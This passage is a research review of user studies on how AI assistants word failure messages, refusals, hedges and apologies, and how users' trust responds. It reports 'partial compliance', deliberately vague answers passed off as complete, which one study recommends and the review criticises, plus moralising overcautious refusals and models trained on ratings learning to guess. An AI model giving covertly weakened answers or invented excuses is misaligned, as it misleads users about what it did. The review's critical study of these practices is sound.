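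Participants also explained the hedges differently. About 21 per cent of the first-person group attributed the uncertainty to the AI's limitations, compared with 7 per cent of the impersonal group, who more often mentioned conflicting information or a hard question. In Weiner's terms, first-person wording made the locus of the cause seem more internal to the system. A message such as "I'm worn out" might have the same effect during an outage.

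In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people the same kind of medical questions, with answers from a newer model, GPT-4o mini. They replaced the verbal hedges with a confidence score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of reasoning, or coloured highlighting of uncertain words. None of these raised accuracy, which was 66 per cent without a signal and 62 to 65 per cent with one. The highlighting increased agreement with the AI from 67 to 73 per cent, and participants who saw the diagram clicked links less often (32 against 56 per cent).

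Villavicencio and colleagues' results show that telling users about uncertainty can leave them no more careful, or even less careful, depending on how they are told. The study did not test first-person wording, so it does not replicate the comparison between "I'm not sure" and an impersonal hedge, and no known study from 2025 or 2026 has done so.

### Voice against performance

*Effects of Humanlikeness and Conversational Breakdown on Trust in Chatbots* (Law, Følstad and van As, 2022) came closer to comparing failure messages. In the study, 251 people, mostly British and American, carried out three tasks with a fictional bank's chatbot. Some used "Robin", which had a human avatar, used the first person and made small talk. The others used a terse "automated customer service agent". On the second task, finding out how to apply for a loan, the chatbot either understood at once, understood after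 the user rephrased the question, or never understood.

Robin's first failure message began "I am sorry that I was not able to understand your question", while the automated agent's began "Request not identified." Both messages reported the same failure in different voices, but Robin's expressed regret and inability rather than a mood. Participants rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 7. The agents also differed in avatar and small talk, so the effect of the message alone is unknown.

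| Second task | Trust on that task: Robin | Trust on that task: automated agent | Overall trust: Robin | Overall trust: automated agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understood at once | 5.64 | 4.77 | 5.32 | 4.72 |
| Understood after rephrasing | 4.88 | 4.55 | 4.84 | 4.59 |
| Never understood | 1.40 | 1.33 | 3.46 | 3.29 |

Performance affected trust far more than voice did, explaining about 23 per cent of the variance in overall trust, compared with about 2 per cent for voice. The comparison is a little unfair, because a chatbot that never understands the question is an extreme condition, while an avatar and some small talk are mild ones. But both are realistic, and a company choosing between a better persona and fewer failures would gain much more trust from fewer failures.

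The results don't show whether a persona makes users more forgiving of a failure or more disappointed by it. Overall trust was 1.86 points lower after complete failure than after immediate success for Robin, and 1.43 points lower for the automated agent. The larger drop for Robin points towards disappointment, but the difference could easily be chance. Law and colleagues also kept the same voice throughout, so raised expectations and sympathy for the apology could have cancelled each other out. Trust on the failed task was so close to the bottom of the scale in both groups that a difference between the voices would have been hard to see.

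Participants' comments may reflect their mental models of the agents. After a complete failure, the 47 users of the automated agent mentioned algorithms and automation 25 times, and the 42 users of Robin did so 14 times. No other group mentioned them more than five times. This fits Dennett's expectation that people switch to mechanical explanations when a system breaks down. Robin's voice may have made some users slower to switch, but Law and colleagues did not test the difference between the two voices, so this would need further research.

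In a later experiment, described in *Conversational Breakdown in a Customer Service Chatbot* (Følstad, Law and van As, 2024), 257 people carried out three banking and insurance tasks of high or low importance. The chatbot failed on the first, second or third task, or on none. Overall trust was lower when the failure was more recent, but trust on individual tasks and users' mood recovered if the next task went well. Task importance did not affect the ratings afterwards.

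The effect of timing matters for outage messages, although Følstad and colleagues did not vary the chatbot's voice. An outage usually ends the session, so the message is the last thing the user reads, and no later success can make up for the failure. A mood line that annoys users would therefore do so at a bad time. However, both customer service experiments relied on ratings and did not measure whether a recent failure makes people reject good answers.

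### Adding a mood to the first person

First-person messages can suggest different next steps to the user. "I'm not sure" is a reason to check the answer, "I was not able to understand" is a reason to rephrase the question, and "I'm worn out" is a reason to wait. No assistant in these experiments claimed to be tired, bored or unwilling, so the results can't show whether such a message would affect trust because it claims a feeling or because it doesn't give the cause of the failure.

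An experiment could separate them by describing the same server overload in four ways:

| Message | What it adds or changes |
|---|---|
| "The assistant can't answer right now." | Baseline, with no pronoun, mood or cause |
| "I can't answer right now." | Adds the first person |
| "I'm too tired to answer right now." | Adds a mood to the first person |
| "I can't answer right now because the servers are overloaded." | Gives the real cause in place of the mood |

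After the overload, participants would receive a mixture of right and wrong answers and decide which to accept, as in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. If users treat tiredness as a sign of careless work, the mood line should make them check later answers more, much as "I'm not sure" did. If they find it charming, they may rate the assistant as warmer and check no more than before. More checking would catch some errors, but for the wrong reason, since an overloaded server usually delays answers without making them less accurate.

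## Experiments on how refusals and limits are worded

Refusals suit experiments because a researcher can word the same refusal in several ways and ask people what they think of each. Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) did this in *As an AI language model, I cannot*, with one study on technical limits and one on policy restrictions. Both studies compared four styles of denial: baseline, factual, diverting and opinionated.

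In an invented example, a user asks an assistant to book a flight. A baseline denial might be "I can't do that", and a factual one might be "I can't do that because I have no access to booking sites." A diverting denial might offer to compare routes instead. An opinionated one might be "I don't think a chatbot should be spending your money."

Participants found the baseline denials, which were brief and gave no reason, significantly more frustrating than the other styles, and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting style.

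The opinionated style is the closest of the four to a character speaking, since an opinion needs somebody to hold it. But it resembles "I'd rather not" more than "I'm worn out today". An opinion about a request will presumably be the same tomorrow, so a user who takes it seriously might argue with the assistant but has no reason to wait. Wester and colleagues' studies therefore test one feature of a character, its opinions, and provide little evidence about moods. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, later adapted the other three styles but not the opinionated one.

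### Refusals compared with a full answer

Zheng and colleagues had 480 people in the United States each rate eight chatbot replies on scales from 1 to 7. Participants picked topics from a list, then read a query and an assigned motive for asking it. For example, someone who asked for classic jokes might be a humorist compiling a coffee-table book or a person looking for material to offend certain groups. The reply was either a full answer or one of four kinds of refusal, all written in advance by GPT-4o.

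The first row of the table shows the estimated ratings for a full answer, and the other rows show how much each refusal changed them.

| Reply | Typical wording | Satisfaction | Transparency | Would use again | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | "Sure! Here's one" | 5.52 | 5.35 | 5.49 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance | General remarks, no mention of refusing | −1.41 | −0.94 | −1.21 | +1.11 |
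| Redirection | "I can't provide specifics on that topic, but" | −2.74 | −1.77 | −2.25 | +2.27 |
| Refusal with a reason | "I cannot assist with that because" | −2.68 | −1.10 | −2.19 | +2.31 |
| Direct refusal | "I can't answer that." | −3.45 | −2.63 | −2.98 | +2.85 |

Compared with a direct refusal, giving a reason recovered more than half of the lost transparency but less than a quarter of the lost satisfaction, because people still wanted the answer. Redirection satisfied participants about as well as a reason did, but they found it clearly less transparent. A company that looked only at satisfaction would see no drawback to replacing the reason with something pleasant, such as an offer to talk about another subject. A mood line might likewise make a reply seem less transparent without lowering satisfaction. However, the transparency ratings measure only how open a reply seemed, and Zheng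 and colleagues did not check whether participants understood why the chatbot refused.

Partial compliance did best by far, and Zheng and colleagues recommend it. They define it as a reply that appears cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete, without saying that anything is missing. Participants noticed a difference, rating it 1.34 points less compliant than a full answer, compared with 4.18 points less for a direct refusal. But the questionnaire asked them about compliance after every reply, which doesn't happen in ordinary use. A user who gets a vague answer may conclude that the assistant knows little about the subject, when a rule kept it from saying more. This is the clearest case in these experiments of wording that people like but that is likely to mislead them.

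The motive mattered much less than the wording. Zheng and colleagues call its effect negligible, but in a further analysis they conclude that people with malicious motives reacted worse to refusals than people with benign ones. That conclusion appears to be mistaken, because the analysis included the motive, the type of reply, and whether the system had correctly answered a benign user or refused a malicious one. The first two fully determine the third, so the regression has no unique solution and its separate coefficients can't be interpreted.

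The study's estimates show that participants were about 0.7 points more satisfied with a direct refusal when the user they played had a malicious motive, and about 0.6 points more satisfied with a reasoned refusal. The motive made no difference for partial compliance. Participants playing someone with bad intentions presumably expected a refusal, while those playing the humorist didn't know what was wrong with asking for jokes. If so, users with innocent requests most need to hear the reason for a refusal.

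### How long a reason keeps working

Nahar and colleagues studied how repeated refusals affect user satisfaction. They divided participants into five groups and showed each person 18 answers. These included no refusals for one group, two refusals for two groups, and four refusals for the other two. In one of the two-refusal groups and one of the four-refusal groups, every refusal explained that the system either couldn't find enough relevant information or had found conflicting information. Half of the remaining answers, which covered subjects such as health, law and finance, were true and half were false. Participants rated their satisfaction with each answer from 1 to 5.

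When refusals were rare, giving a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale, which is still low. When refusals were frequent, giving a reason raised satisfaction only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance.

Nahar and colleagues infer that explanations can't compensate for a system that repeatedly fails to answer. Repetition may also have weakened the explanations. Participants in the frequent group read each reason twice in the same words, and a sentence that seemed informative the first time may have looked like a stock phrase the second. If people are tired of the phrase, more variants would help, as Clara deSoto recommends for bots with a persona, but if they simply want answers, better writing won't make up for frequent refusals.

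The two stated reasons did equally well, even though they are useful in different ways. A person told that information is missing might try a specialist source, while one told that information conflicts might compare several sources. Perhaps participants were glad of any reason. If so, they might also be satisfied with a persona-voiced message such as "I'm worn out today", which gives them nothing to act on. The experiment did not test personas, and Nahar and colleagues did not include a group that could test this explanation.

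Participants preferred false answers to refusals. They were most satisfied with true answers, less with false ones, and least with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. They did not necessarily recognize the false answers as false, however. On a five-point accuracy scale, the average for all answers was 3.50 and the gap between true and false ones was about 0.8, so the typical false answer scored about 3.1, near the middle, and most participants thought it might be right. They had also not asked the questions themselves and lost nothing if an answer was wrong, so a person deciding on a medicine could feel differently.

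The preference still matters because companies use people's ratings to train their models. Nahar and colleagues point out that a model trained on such ratings may learn to guess when it lacks the answer.

Participants rated the answers of a system that sometimes admitted it couldn't answer as no more accurate than those of a system that never refused, and thought it no more confident in them. It would be reasonable to expect higher ratings, because if a system refuses when it is unsure, the answers it does give should be more reliable.

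Nahar and colleagues treat this as a failure to recognise caution. But they assigned refusals to questions by rotation, and half of the remaining answers were false in every group, so participants would have been wrong to trust the refusing system more. The result shows that refusals don't automatically inflate trust, which is good for calibration in this setting. The experiment couldn't test whether people would come to trust a system that refused at the right moments. Refusals also didn't make people more careful with later answers, as Kim and colleagues' "I'm not sure" seems to have done, although Nahar and colleagues measured only ratings and not whether anyone checked the answers.

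Annoyance with single refusals also had little effect on how participants rated the system overall. At the end, they rated its warmth, competence, trustworthiness and usefulness and said whether they intended to use it, and the combined score hardly differed between the five groups. However, people with a strong *need for cognitive closure*, meaning a dislike of uncertainty and open questions, rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the ones that did. They were also somewhat worse at telling true answers from false ones, so the users most put off by refusals may also be hurt most by confident false answers.

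### How current assistants decline

Researchers specified the wording of most refusals in these experiments. Assistants' own refusals have a more moral tone. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and used another model to classify the replies, after checking its labels against those of human coders. In 77 per cent of cases, the model replied without doing what the user asked. Li and colleagues sorted these refusals by the reason given.

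| Reason | Share of refusals | What the reply presents as the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 70% | The request is harmful, illegal or wrong |
| None | 23% | Nothing |
| Policy | 6% | The system's rules or guidelines |
| Capacity | 1% | Something the system lacks, such as a tool, data or feelings |

Every request in the set was harmful, so the table doesn't measure how often assistants mention capacity in ordinary use, where many refusals concern a missing tool or missing data. It does show that models seldom mention a rule when one is probably involved, and instead present the refusal as a moral judgment. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 92 per cent of its refusals. The older GPT-4o usually gave no reason at all, which was the case in 92 per cent of its refusals.

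Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, analysed the language of chatbots' refusals and found that they open with contrition but then raise the moral stakes by advising users on what is "important" and "not appropriate". According to Li and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90 per cent of refusals, while those released in early 2026 did so in 4 per cent or fewer. Refusals still pass moral judgment, however. Even when the request concerned suicide or self-harm, about 40 per cent of refusals described it as wrong, which Li and colleagues consider risky for people who may already feel ashamed. They did not test how users react.

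These replies rarely express a mood. One category in Li and colleagues' scheme covers both refusals that express reluctance or discomfort without directly declining and replies that contain no refusal phrase. Together they make up only 10 per cent. A persona that claimed to be tired would depart from current practice.

A refusal on ethical grounds, however, resembles a persona-voiced message in one way. "I won't help with this because it could hurt someone" presents a speaker with values and obscures the company that trained the model, much as a message about the assistant's mood does. But the ethical reason may be accurate. Training may have given the model a general disposition to avoid harm, with no specific rule about the request. In that case, the moral reason describes the system better than a reference to policy would, whereas a claim of tiredness can't be defended as accurate in this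 way.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's guidance asks for less moralising than Li and colleagues found. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec calls for brief refusals that don't accuse users or speculate about their intentions. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lists unrequested lecturing among the faults of an overcautious assistant. It says Claude should be open about declining, though it need not always give the reason, and should tell users what it can't help with so they can look for help elsewhere. It also says that passing off a deliberately weakened answer as a full one is dishonest. That would rule out partial compliance as Zheng and colleagues define it, which was the type of refusal their participants liked best.

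A mood line such as "I'm not up to that today" would satisfy some of this guidance, since it is brief, accuses nobody and makes clear that no answer is coming. But it defeats the purpose of the constitution's rule about looking elsewhere, because it implies that the user could try again tomorrow instead.

### What a mood line would hide

Suppose a woman photographs a bottle of painkillers and asks an assistant how much to give her dog. The assistant might refuse for any of these reasons:

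- It can't read images. She can type out what is on the label and ask again.
- It has no reliable information about that drug in dogs. Rephrasing won't help, and she should call a vet.
- The operator's rules exclude advice on doses. Rephrasing won't help here either, but the vet will, and if she thinks the rule is too strict she can complain to the operator.

"I'm not up to medical questions today" fits all three cases equally well, and waiting helps in none of them.

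Plain wording can be nearly as uninformative. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) quote a refusal that a model generated: "As an AI model, I can't talk about political figures like Edward Snowden." "Can't" might mean that the model is unable to or that it isn't allowed to. "As an AI model" makes inability sound more likely, although a model that can name Snowden can evidently write about him. The sentence in Nahar and colleagues' experiment, "I'm unable to answer that question", is ambiguous in the same way.

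The experiments offer little evidence on whether users would act on such information. Both reasons in Nahar and colleagues' study concerned missing or conflicting knowledge, while the refusals in Zheng and colleagues' study concerned safety, so neither study compared a limit with a rule. Neither team asked participants what they thought the obstacle was or what they would do next. They measured how people felt about a refusal, and wording can improve those feelings without improving what people do next. Partial compliance probably has this effect.

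A model may also be a poor source for the reason behind its own refusal, so a user told that "the rules" forbid an answer may be getting a plausible guess. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) warns that models often present unreliable explanations of their own output as fact. Users can't easily check these explanations because the company policies behind refusals are opaque and change often, according to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025).

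Some refusal messages can come from a better source, the filter that blocked the request. Noels and colleagues' examples include a bare error message, "safety filter violated", which a persona writer would reject. But if the filter itself triggers the message, the wording is tied to the actual cause, and a developer could make it friendlier without losing that connection.

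## Experiments on apologies, excuses and explanations after errors

Unlike a refusal, an error gives the user an answer, which they then discover, perhaps too late, is wrong. The assistant's next message can try to soothe the user, explain what happened, or both. In *AI Apology*, a review of research on apologies by AI systems, Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024) call these the affective and informative functions of an apology. They list twelve parts that an apology can contain, including the word "sorry", regret, an explanation and an offer to put things right.

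After an apology, users may like the message, trust the system again or know what to do next, but none of these guarantees the others. Harland and colleagues mention a 2017 robot study in which apologies made people like the robot again but did less to restore their opinion of its intelligence.

### Which apologies people prefer

*Who's Sorry Now* compares sympathy with explanation most directly. Its 162 participants read conversations in which a fictional user, Alice, catches a chatbot's mistake. The chatbot gets a reservation time wrong, cites an article that doesn't exist, or suggests nursing and teaching to Alice, who asks whether it would have said the same to a boy. Participants then chose between two apologies of different types. An apology could be rote (a bare "I'm sorry"), explanatory (with a cause) or empathic (with concern for the people affected). The same correction followed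 each one.

The percentages in the paper imply that the explanatory apology won about 60 per cent of its pairings, the empathic one 49 per cent and the rote one 41 per cent, where chance would give 50. The order depended on the mistake:

- For the reservation time, participants clearly preferred the explanation to empathy, and empathy to the bare "I'm sorry".
- For the sexist career advice, they clearly preferred empathy to both alternatives. The explanation, which mentioned stereotypes in the training data, did no better than "I'm sorry", and some participants read it as an excuse.
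- For the invented article, no preference was statistically clear, although the explanation came first.

Explaining the cause of a mistake can sound like an excuse when the mistake is a moral one. Among participants who rejected an explanatory apology, 12 per cent complained of excuses or blame-shifting, and 19 per cent said it contained unnecessary information. People who chose the rote apology mostly liked its brevity.

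The result for the invented article shows why a preference is a poor guide to usefulness. Participants had no clear preference between the explanation and the empathic version. The explanation was that the chatbot composes replies from patterns in its training data and doesn't check them as it goes, so a user who understood it would check the replacement article too. The empathic version mentioned frustration and wasted time, which a researcher who had just looked for a non-existent article would already know about.

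The results fit the idea that people can like a sympathetic message from a chatbot without believing that it has feelings. In their comments, about two thirds of the participants described chatbots as lacking human qualities such as emotion. Those who saw less capacity for thought and feeling in chatbots were more likely to choose empathy, with the odds rising by about 16 per cent for each point on a seven-point scale. This last finding is weak evidence, because the same people made several choices each and the paper doesn't mention adjusting for this.

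The study provides little evidence about trust. Participants rated whether they would trust the chatbot to be right next time for each kind of mistake, but not for each apology. They were more willing to trust it after the reservation error than after the other two. They also compared apologies side by side and saw Alice accept every correction with thanks. A real user sees only one message and may still have the wrong answer.

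### Excuses in character

None of those apologies gave the chatbot's own state as the cause. In an earlier experiment, a smart speaker used an excuse closer to that: "I'm sorry, my IQ is still recharging, please repeat it again". People found the neutral version, "I'm sorry, I didn't understand, please repeat it again", more sincere. *Owning Mistakes Sincerely* (Mahmood, Fung and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment as a test of humour, but "recharging" is also a machine's version of tiredness, so the comparison resembles one between "I'm worn out" and a plain admission. Both versions ask the user to repeat the request, so that instruction can't explain the difference in sincerity. However, the neutral version gives no technical cause, and finding a message more sincere may not lead people to trust the speaker more.

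Mahmood and colleagues used similar jokes in an experiment where 37 people, mostly young women, ordered items through five simulated voice assistants. Each assistant confused two meanings of a word, such as a hair bow and an archery bow, then found the right item on the second attempt. Four apologised afterwards, in a serious or joking tone, and either took the blame or put it on the engineering team. The fifth just said "Let's try that again" before correcting itself.

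One joking assistant took the blame but added that "English is not natural for agents, we understand ones and zeros better". The other blamed a system update, called it "Embarrassing", and complained about the engineers: "Sometimes I don't know what they're doing behind my back". This second reply is a persona-voiced failure message that states an emotion and a grievance. Participants rated each assistant from 1 to 5.

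| Apology | Admitted the mistake as its own | Likeable |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, takes the blame | 4.57 | 4.26 |
| Joking, takes the blame | 3.81 | 3.68 |
| Serious, blames the engineers | 2.16 | 3.60 |
| Joking, blames the engineers | 1.92 | 3.49 |
| No apology | 2.54 | 3.81 |

Participants liked the assistant that seriously took the blame most. They also rated it more intelligent than the other three assistants that apologised (4.22 versus 3.61 to 3.78). The embarrassed assistant scored lowest for likeability, although the difference from the assistant that didn't apologise could be due to chance.

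Comparing the two assistants that took the blame gives the best evidence on the effect of the character's voice, because both correctly explained that several items matched the same word. The joke still made the assistant seem less likeable and less intelligent. It also made people less sure that the assistant had admitted its mistake, so they may have taken the joke as a way of avoiding responsibility.

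The comparison between taking the blame and blaming the engineers is harder to interpret because the explanations also differed in accuracy. When the assistant took the blame, it named the real cause, a word with two meanings, but when it blamed the engineers, it guessed at a faulty update. Participants had just watched it confuse two kinds of bow, so they had good reason to doubt the update story. They may have disliked the false explanation more than the shifted blame.

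People were also less willing to use the assistant that blamed the engineers in a serious tone than the one that didn't apologise (3.24 against 3.81). Mahmood and colleagues conclude that no apology is better than a bad one. That may be too general for an experiment with 37 people and one clear result of this kind, but the result suggests that an apology is harmless only if the rest of the message is sound.

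A joke may work better for small mistakes. Kim, Cha and Jo plan to test this with a simulated warehouse robot that either delivers a box late or fetches the wrong one, but they have published only the design (*Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology*, 2026). The humour in such tests is gentler than some real messages, such as a Replit coding agent's claim that it had "panicked".

### Warmth that irritates

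Users sometimes respond well to a chatbot that claims feelings. Bowman, Cooney and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring How Politeness Impacts the User Experience of Chatbots*, gave 39 young adults three chatbots for recording their mood. The direct one asked "What have you done today?" The apologetic one began "Sorry to bother you", and the caring one began "Great to see you!" and later said it was curious how the user had slept. Participants pretended to be in a mildly pleasant situation, such as meeting friends after work, and rated each chatbot on seven-point scales.

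| Rating | Direct | Apologetic | Caring |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much they liked it | 3.46 | 3.97 | 4.77 |
| How much they trusted it | 3.33 | 3.64 | 4.21 |
| How much they wanted to continue with it | 3.79 | 3.97 | 4.56 |

The caring chatbot clearly did better than the direct one on all three, while the apologetic one did not. One participant said of the caring chatbot, "I know it's just a bot", but added that it seemed happy to see them. As in *Who's Sorry Now*, people enjoyed the wording even though they knew a chatbot has no feelings.

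The averages don't show that some people objected strongly. A few found the caring chatbot pushy, and others became suspicious of its interest in them. One asked, "What are you doing with my data?" Many found the apologetic chatbot condescending or sarcastic, particularly when it ended with "That wasn't too hard was it". They also saw no reason for it to apologise for asking questions, since users would have chosen to install it.

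These chatbots hadn't failed at anything, so the study can't show how people would respond to the same warmth after an error. Trust may also have meant something different here, such as a willingness to confide in the chatbot, which doesn't require it to be accurate. Bowman and colleagues describe a study of a driving assistant in which polite language improved people's experience in normal driving but made it worse when something went wrong. This suggests that a voice people enjoy in everyday use may not help during a failure.

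### Can a chatbot's apology be more than rote?

Some philosophers think chatbot apologies are empty. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Beyond bullshit*, argue that chatbots only echo what people say and probably lack the linguistic and moral agency needed to apologise. If so, even a long and sympathetic apology is little better than the recording that apologises to callers on hold. *Who's Sorry Now* calls such a recording a *rote apology*, one that is entirely scripted and triggered by mechanical conditions.

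*Who's Sorry Now*, which Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz also co-wrote with others, gives a partial reply. Unlike a recording, a chatbot can compose a new apology for each occasion and include details of what went wrong. Users may also treat its words as a kind of pretence, much as they do with fiction. The experiment required only words that would count as an apology if a person said them sincerely.

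This reply works better for explanations than for feelings. The philosopher Nick Smith lists twelve features of a full apology, including an accurate account of the facts, a commitment to reform, sincere intentions and emotions such as guilt. A chatbot can give the facts whether or not it feels guilty, and a user who wants to know why a reservation was wrong may need nothing more. But if the user wants someone to answer for a sexist suggestion, pretended guilt won't help much. The company is better placed to accept responsibility and promise a change.

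The reply also doesn't cover most outage messages. If a server overload triggers a stored line such as "Sorry, I'm worn out today", the apology is rote, although it sounds personal. Even a newly composed apology may be poor evidence of an error, because chatbots tend to apologise whenever a user objects. A user who challenges a correct answer and receives a warm apology could trust the wrong answer instead.

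### Getting trust back

Experiments on *trust repair*, meaning what a system says or does to restore trust after a failure, have had mixed results on whether the system should take the blame. Kim and Song (2021), in *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust?*, had 193 people make 40 investment choices in a stock-market game with advice from an AI agent. The agent either had a human icon and called itself "I" or had a picture of a computer and called itself an algorithm. After giving bad advice, it either accepted full responsibility or partly blamed something external, such as an abnormality in the environment.

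The human-like agent regained more trust when it took the full blame, whereas the machine-like agent regained more when it named an outside cause. The human-like agent accepted responsibility for its own advice in the game, so the equivalent for an assistant with a persona would be closer to "I got that wrong, and it was my fault" than to "I'm worn out." Tiredness is a cause inside the character, but it is an excuse that avoids responsibility, so the result doesn't favour "I'm worn out" over "The server is overloaded."

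Like Google's advice on apologies, self-blame has the drawback of hiding the server failure during an outage. A machine-like assistant avoids this conflict because an accurate outage notice already names an outside cause.

A later experiment, *I believe AI can learn from the error* (2023), makes the case for self-blame less certain. It used a similar game with 150 people and varied whether they thought of the agent's abilities as fixed or able to improve. Overall, trust fell less when the agent blamed an outside cause than when it blamed itself. Mahmood and colleagues did not measure trust, but their participants liked the serious assistant better when it took the blame. This may be because the alternative was to blame its own engineers, which can look disloyal even when they are at fault. In the investment game, an unusual market was a believable reason for bad advice.

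Explanations may help in a different way, by making a robot seem more honest. *Do You Still Trust Me?* (Esterwood and Robert, 2021) divides trustworthiness into ability, goodwill and integrity, or honesty. In the experiment described in the University of Michigan's *Robots who goof*, people worked beside a robot that sometimes picked up the wrong box. It then apologised, denied the mistake, promised to do better or said, "I see that was the wrong serial number". The researchers call this last response an explanation, and it did the most for the robot's perceived integrity, whether the robot looked human or mechanical. It identified the wrong detail but not why the robot got it wrong, so people may have valued the specific admission more than any insight into the cause.

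More trust is not always better. If an agent's advice remains as unreliable as before, an apology that fully restores trust will lead people to accept more bad advice. Researchers can detect this only by counting how much good and bad advice people accept, as in the experiment on "I'm not sure".

Behaviour can also differ from stated trust. Konopka and Wiesche compared apologies and follow-up questions with two more technical responses: showing what had influenced the system's answer and offering alternatives. According to TU Dortmund's *Publication of a Study on AI Explainability and Trust Repair*, the 261 participants reported similar trust after both types, but more of them kept using the system after the technical responses. Continued use does not show whether their trust matched the system's reliability, and some people may have continued because a list of alternatives gave them something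 to click.

### Knowing what to do next

Fuller explanations seem to help people understand both a failure and the system behind it. In *REX*, an online study by Lee, Praveena and Mutlu (2024), 162 people read about a household robot that couldn't carry out a request. For example, it put groceries on the table instead of the kitchen counter because another family member had told it not to put them on the counter. Each participant saw four versions of one story. The results table shows how often participants approved of the robot's action and found its explanation helpful.

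| Robot's response | Action appropriate | Explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing and explains nothing | 25% | 14% |
| Acts and names the type of problem | 48% | 58% |
| Acts and gives the reason for the problem | 68% | 83% |
| Acts and gives the reasons for the problem and for its choice | 77% | 93% |

The robot acted the same way in the last three versions, but approval rose from 48 to 77 per cent as the explanation became fuller, and trust also rose. Participants saw every version, which probably made the differences more obvious than they would be in a real home. In the first version the robot neither acted nor explained, so comparisons among the other three better isolate the effect of the explanation.

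People given a vague reason did not know what to do next. One participant, told only that the request conflicted with existing rules, asked "what rules? Why?" After the two fuller explanations, about a quarter of the responses mentioned understanding the robot's abilities better or knowing how to adjust future requests. One person decided to say "kitchen" instead of "kitchen table" next time, so the robot could choose a suitable place. They could not have learned this from an excuse like "I'm not in the mood for groceries". However, participants only described what they would do, and no one made a second request to test it.

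Explaining a decision did not always make it acceptable to participants. When the robot couldn't walk the dogs and opened the back door instead, 65 per cent considered this inappropriate. In a follow-up with 24 people, several didn't want the robot to act on its own if safety was at risk. Explaining a bad decision clearly can help users see that they need to step in, even if it makes them trust the robot less.

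A short instruction after a failure is sometimes enough. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people solved puzzles with a robot arm that froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to pick one up. After a failure, the robot said nothing, said that something might have gone wrong and asked the person to fix it if necessary, or named the mistake and apologised. When it named a wrong placement or a failed grip, it also corrected it.

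For those two mistakes, people trusted the robot more if it acknowledged the failure, and the vague message earned about as much trust as the specific one. The experiment had only about 18 cases of each combination of mistake and response, so it could have missed a modest difference. The robot that named its mistake also fixed it, so the trust it received can't be attributed to its explanation alone.

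The vague message gave no cause but told people they could step in. One participant called the instruction "very clear", while another would have preferred the robot to fix the problem itself. A participant recalled that when the robot stayed silent, "I didn't know what I should do next". A persona-voiced message that says only "I'm feeling clumsy today" would acknowledge the failure without giving its cause or telling people what to do.

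Acknowledging the freeze made no clear difference to trust. Tabatabaei and colleagues suggest that the admission may have drawn attention to a pause that people would otherwise have ignored, although their comparison doesn't establish this. The freeze ended by itself, and people had nothing to fix. In an hour-long outage, they would have to decide whether to wait, and a message saying when the service should return would help.

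## Experiments on who gets the blame

A failure message can affect whether users look for a cause and, if so, whom they blame. Most experiments on these questions vary how human a chatbot or robot seems but not its mood, so they test only part of what a persona-voiced message does. Their results also seem to conflict on whether human-likeness makes users more forgiving.

### Errors that seem normal

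Brendel, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial Normality* that a small mistake seems more normal when a human-like chatbot makes it, because people expect humans to make mistakes. They use the term *situational normality* for the sense that an interaction is going more or less as usual. When an error disturbs that sense, users start looking for the cause and are then more likely to react badly.

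Two experiments mostly supported this account. When people perceived a chatbot as more human, an error seemed less abnormal to them, so they looked less for its cause and stayed more satisfied with the service. This fits Weiner's view that people look for causes when an outcome is both bad and unexpected, since a human-like chatbot's error is just as bad but less surprising.

A company could get less blame for a human-like chatbot's error because fewer users look for the cause, without anyone shifting blame to the character. In a hypothetical example, 60 of 100 users look for the cause of a plain chatbot's error, and half of them, 30 people, blame the company. When the chatbot is human-like, only 30 of 100 look for the cause, and half of them, 15 people, blame the company. A researcher who asked every participant to rate the company's responsibility might miss this effect, because the question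 would make them think about the cause.

Brendel and colleagues consider human-like design important for error-prone chatbots, such as those based on large language models, and less so for chatbots that follow robust scripts. That makes sense for a company that wants satisfied customers, but the design would make users less likely to try to work out why a system fails, and users of error-prone systems have the most to gain from doing so.

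Three of the same researchers had earlier found less support for this mechanism. In *Is It Me, or Is It You?*, Hildebrandt, Brendel and Dennis (2024) proposed that perceived humanness could affect satisfaction through people's judgments about what caused an error (a cognitive route) or through their desire for social contact (an affective route). In two online experiments with 252 participants, they found that perceived humanness increased satisfaction only through the affective route.

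A separate online experiment on users' intentions to speak badly of a service to others suggested a cognitive explanation instead. The more human a chatbot seemed, the more users felt that it had met their expectations. The general finding that human-likeness can protect satisfaction is therefore more settled than the explanation for it.

If that protection also covers answers a language model has invented, it would help customer ratings but might harm trust calibration, because a user who is still content after catching one invented answer may not check the next.

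### Customers who arrive angry

Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion in *Blame the Bot* (2022). They analysed a large set of customer data from an international telecommunications company and ran four experiments. Among customers who were already angry when the chat began, a more human-like chatbot lowered satisfaction, opinion of the company and intention to buy from it. Customers who weren't angry did not react this way.

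Crolic and colleagues explain the result as an expectancy violation, in which a name and a face raise customers' expectations before the chat begins and the chatbot then fails to meet them. Angry customers presumably also have less patience with a chatbot that falls short. Customers' opinions of the company fell too, so the chatbot did not take the blame in the company's place.

*Don't shoot the messenger* (Jones, Neuman and Kazandjian, 2026) also reports dissatisfaction and more negative emotions when customers deal with human-like chatbots during a *process failure*, a fault in how a company delivers a service rather than in what the customer finally gets. A temporary overload is arguably a process failure, because the assistant eventually does the job but keeps the user waiting.

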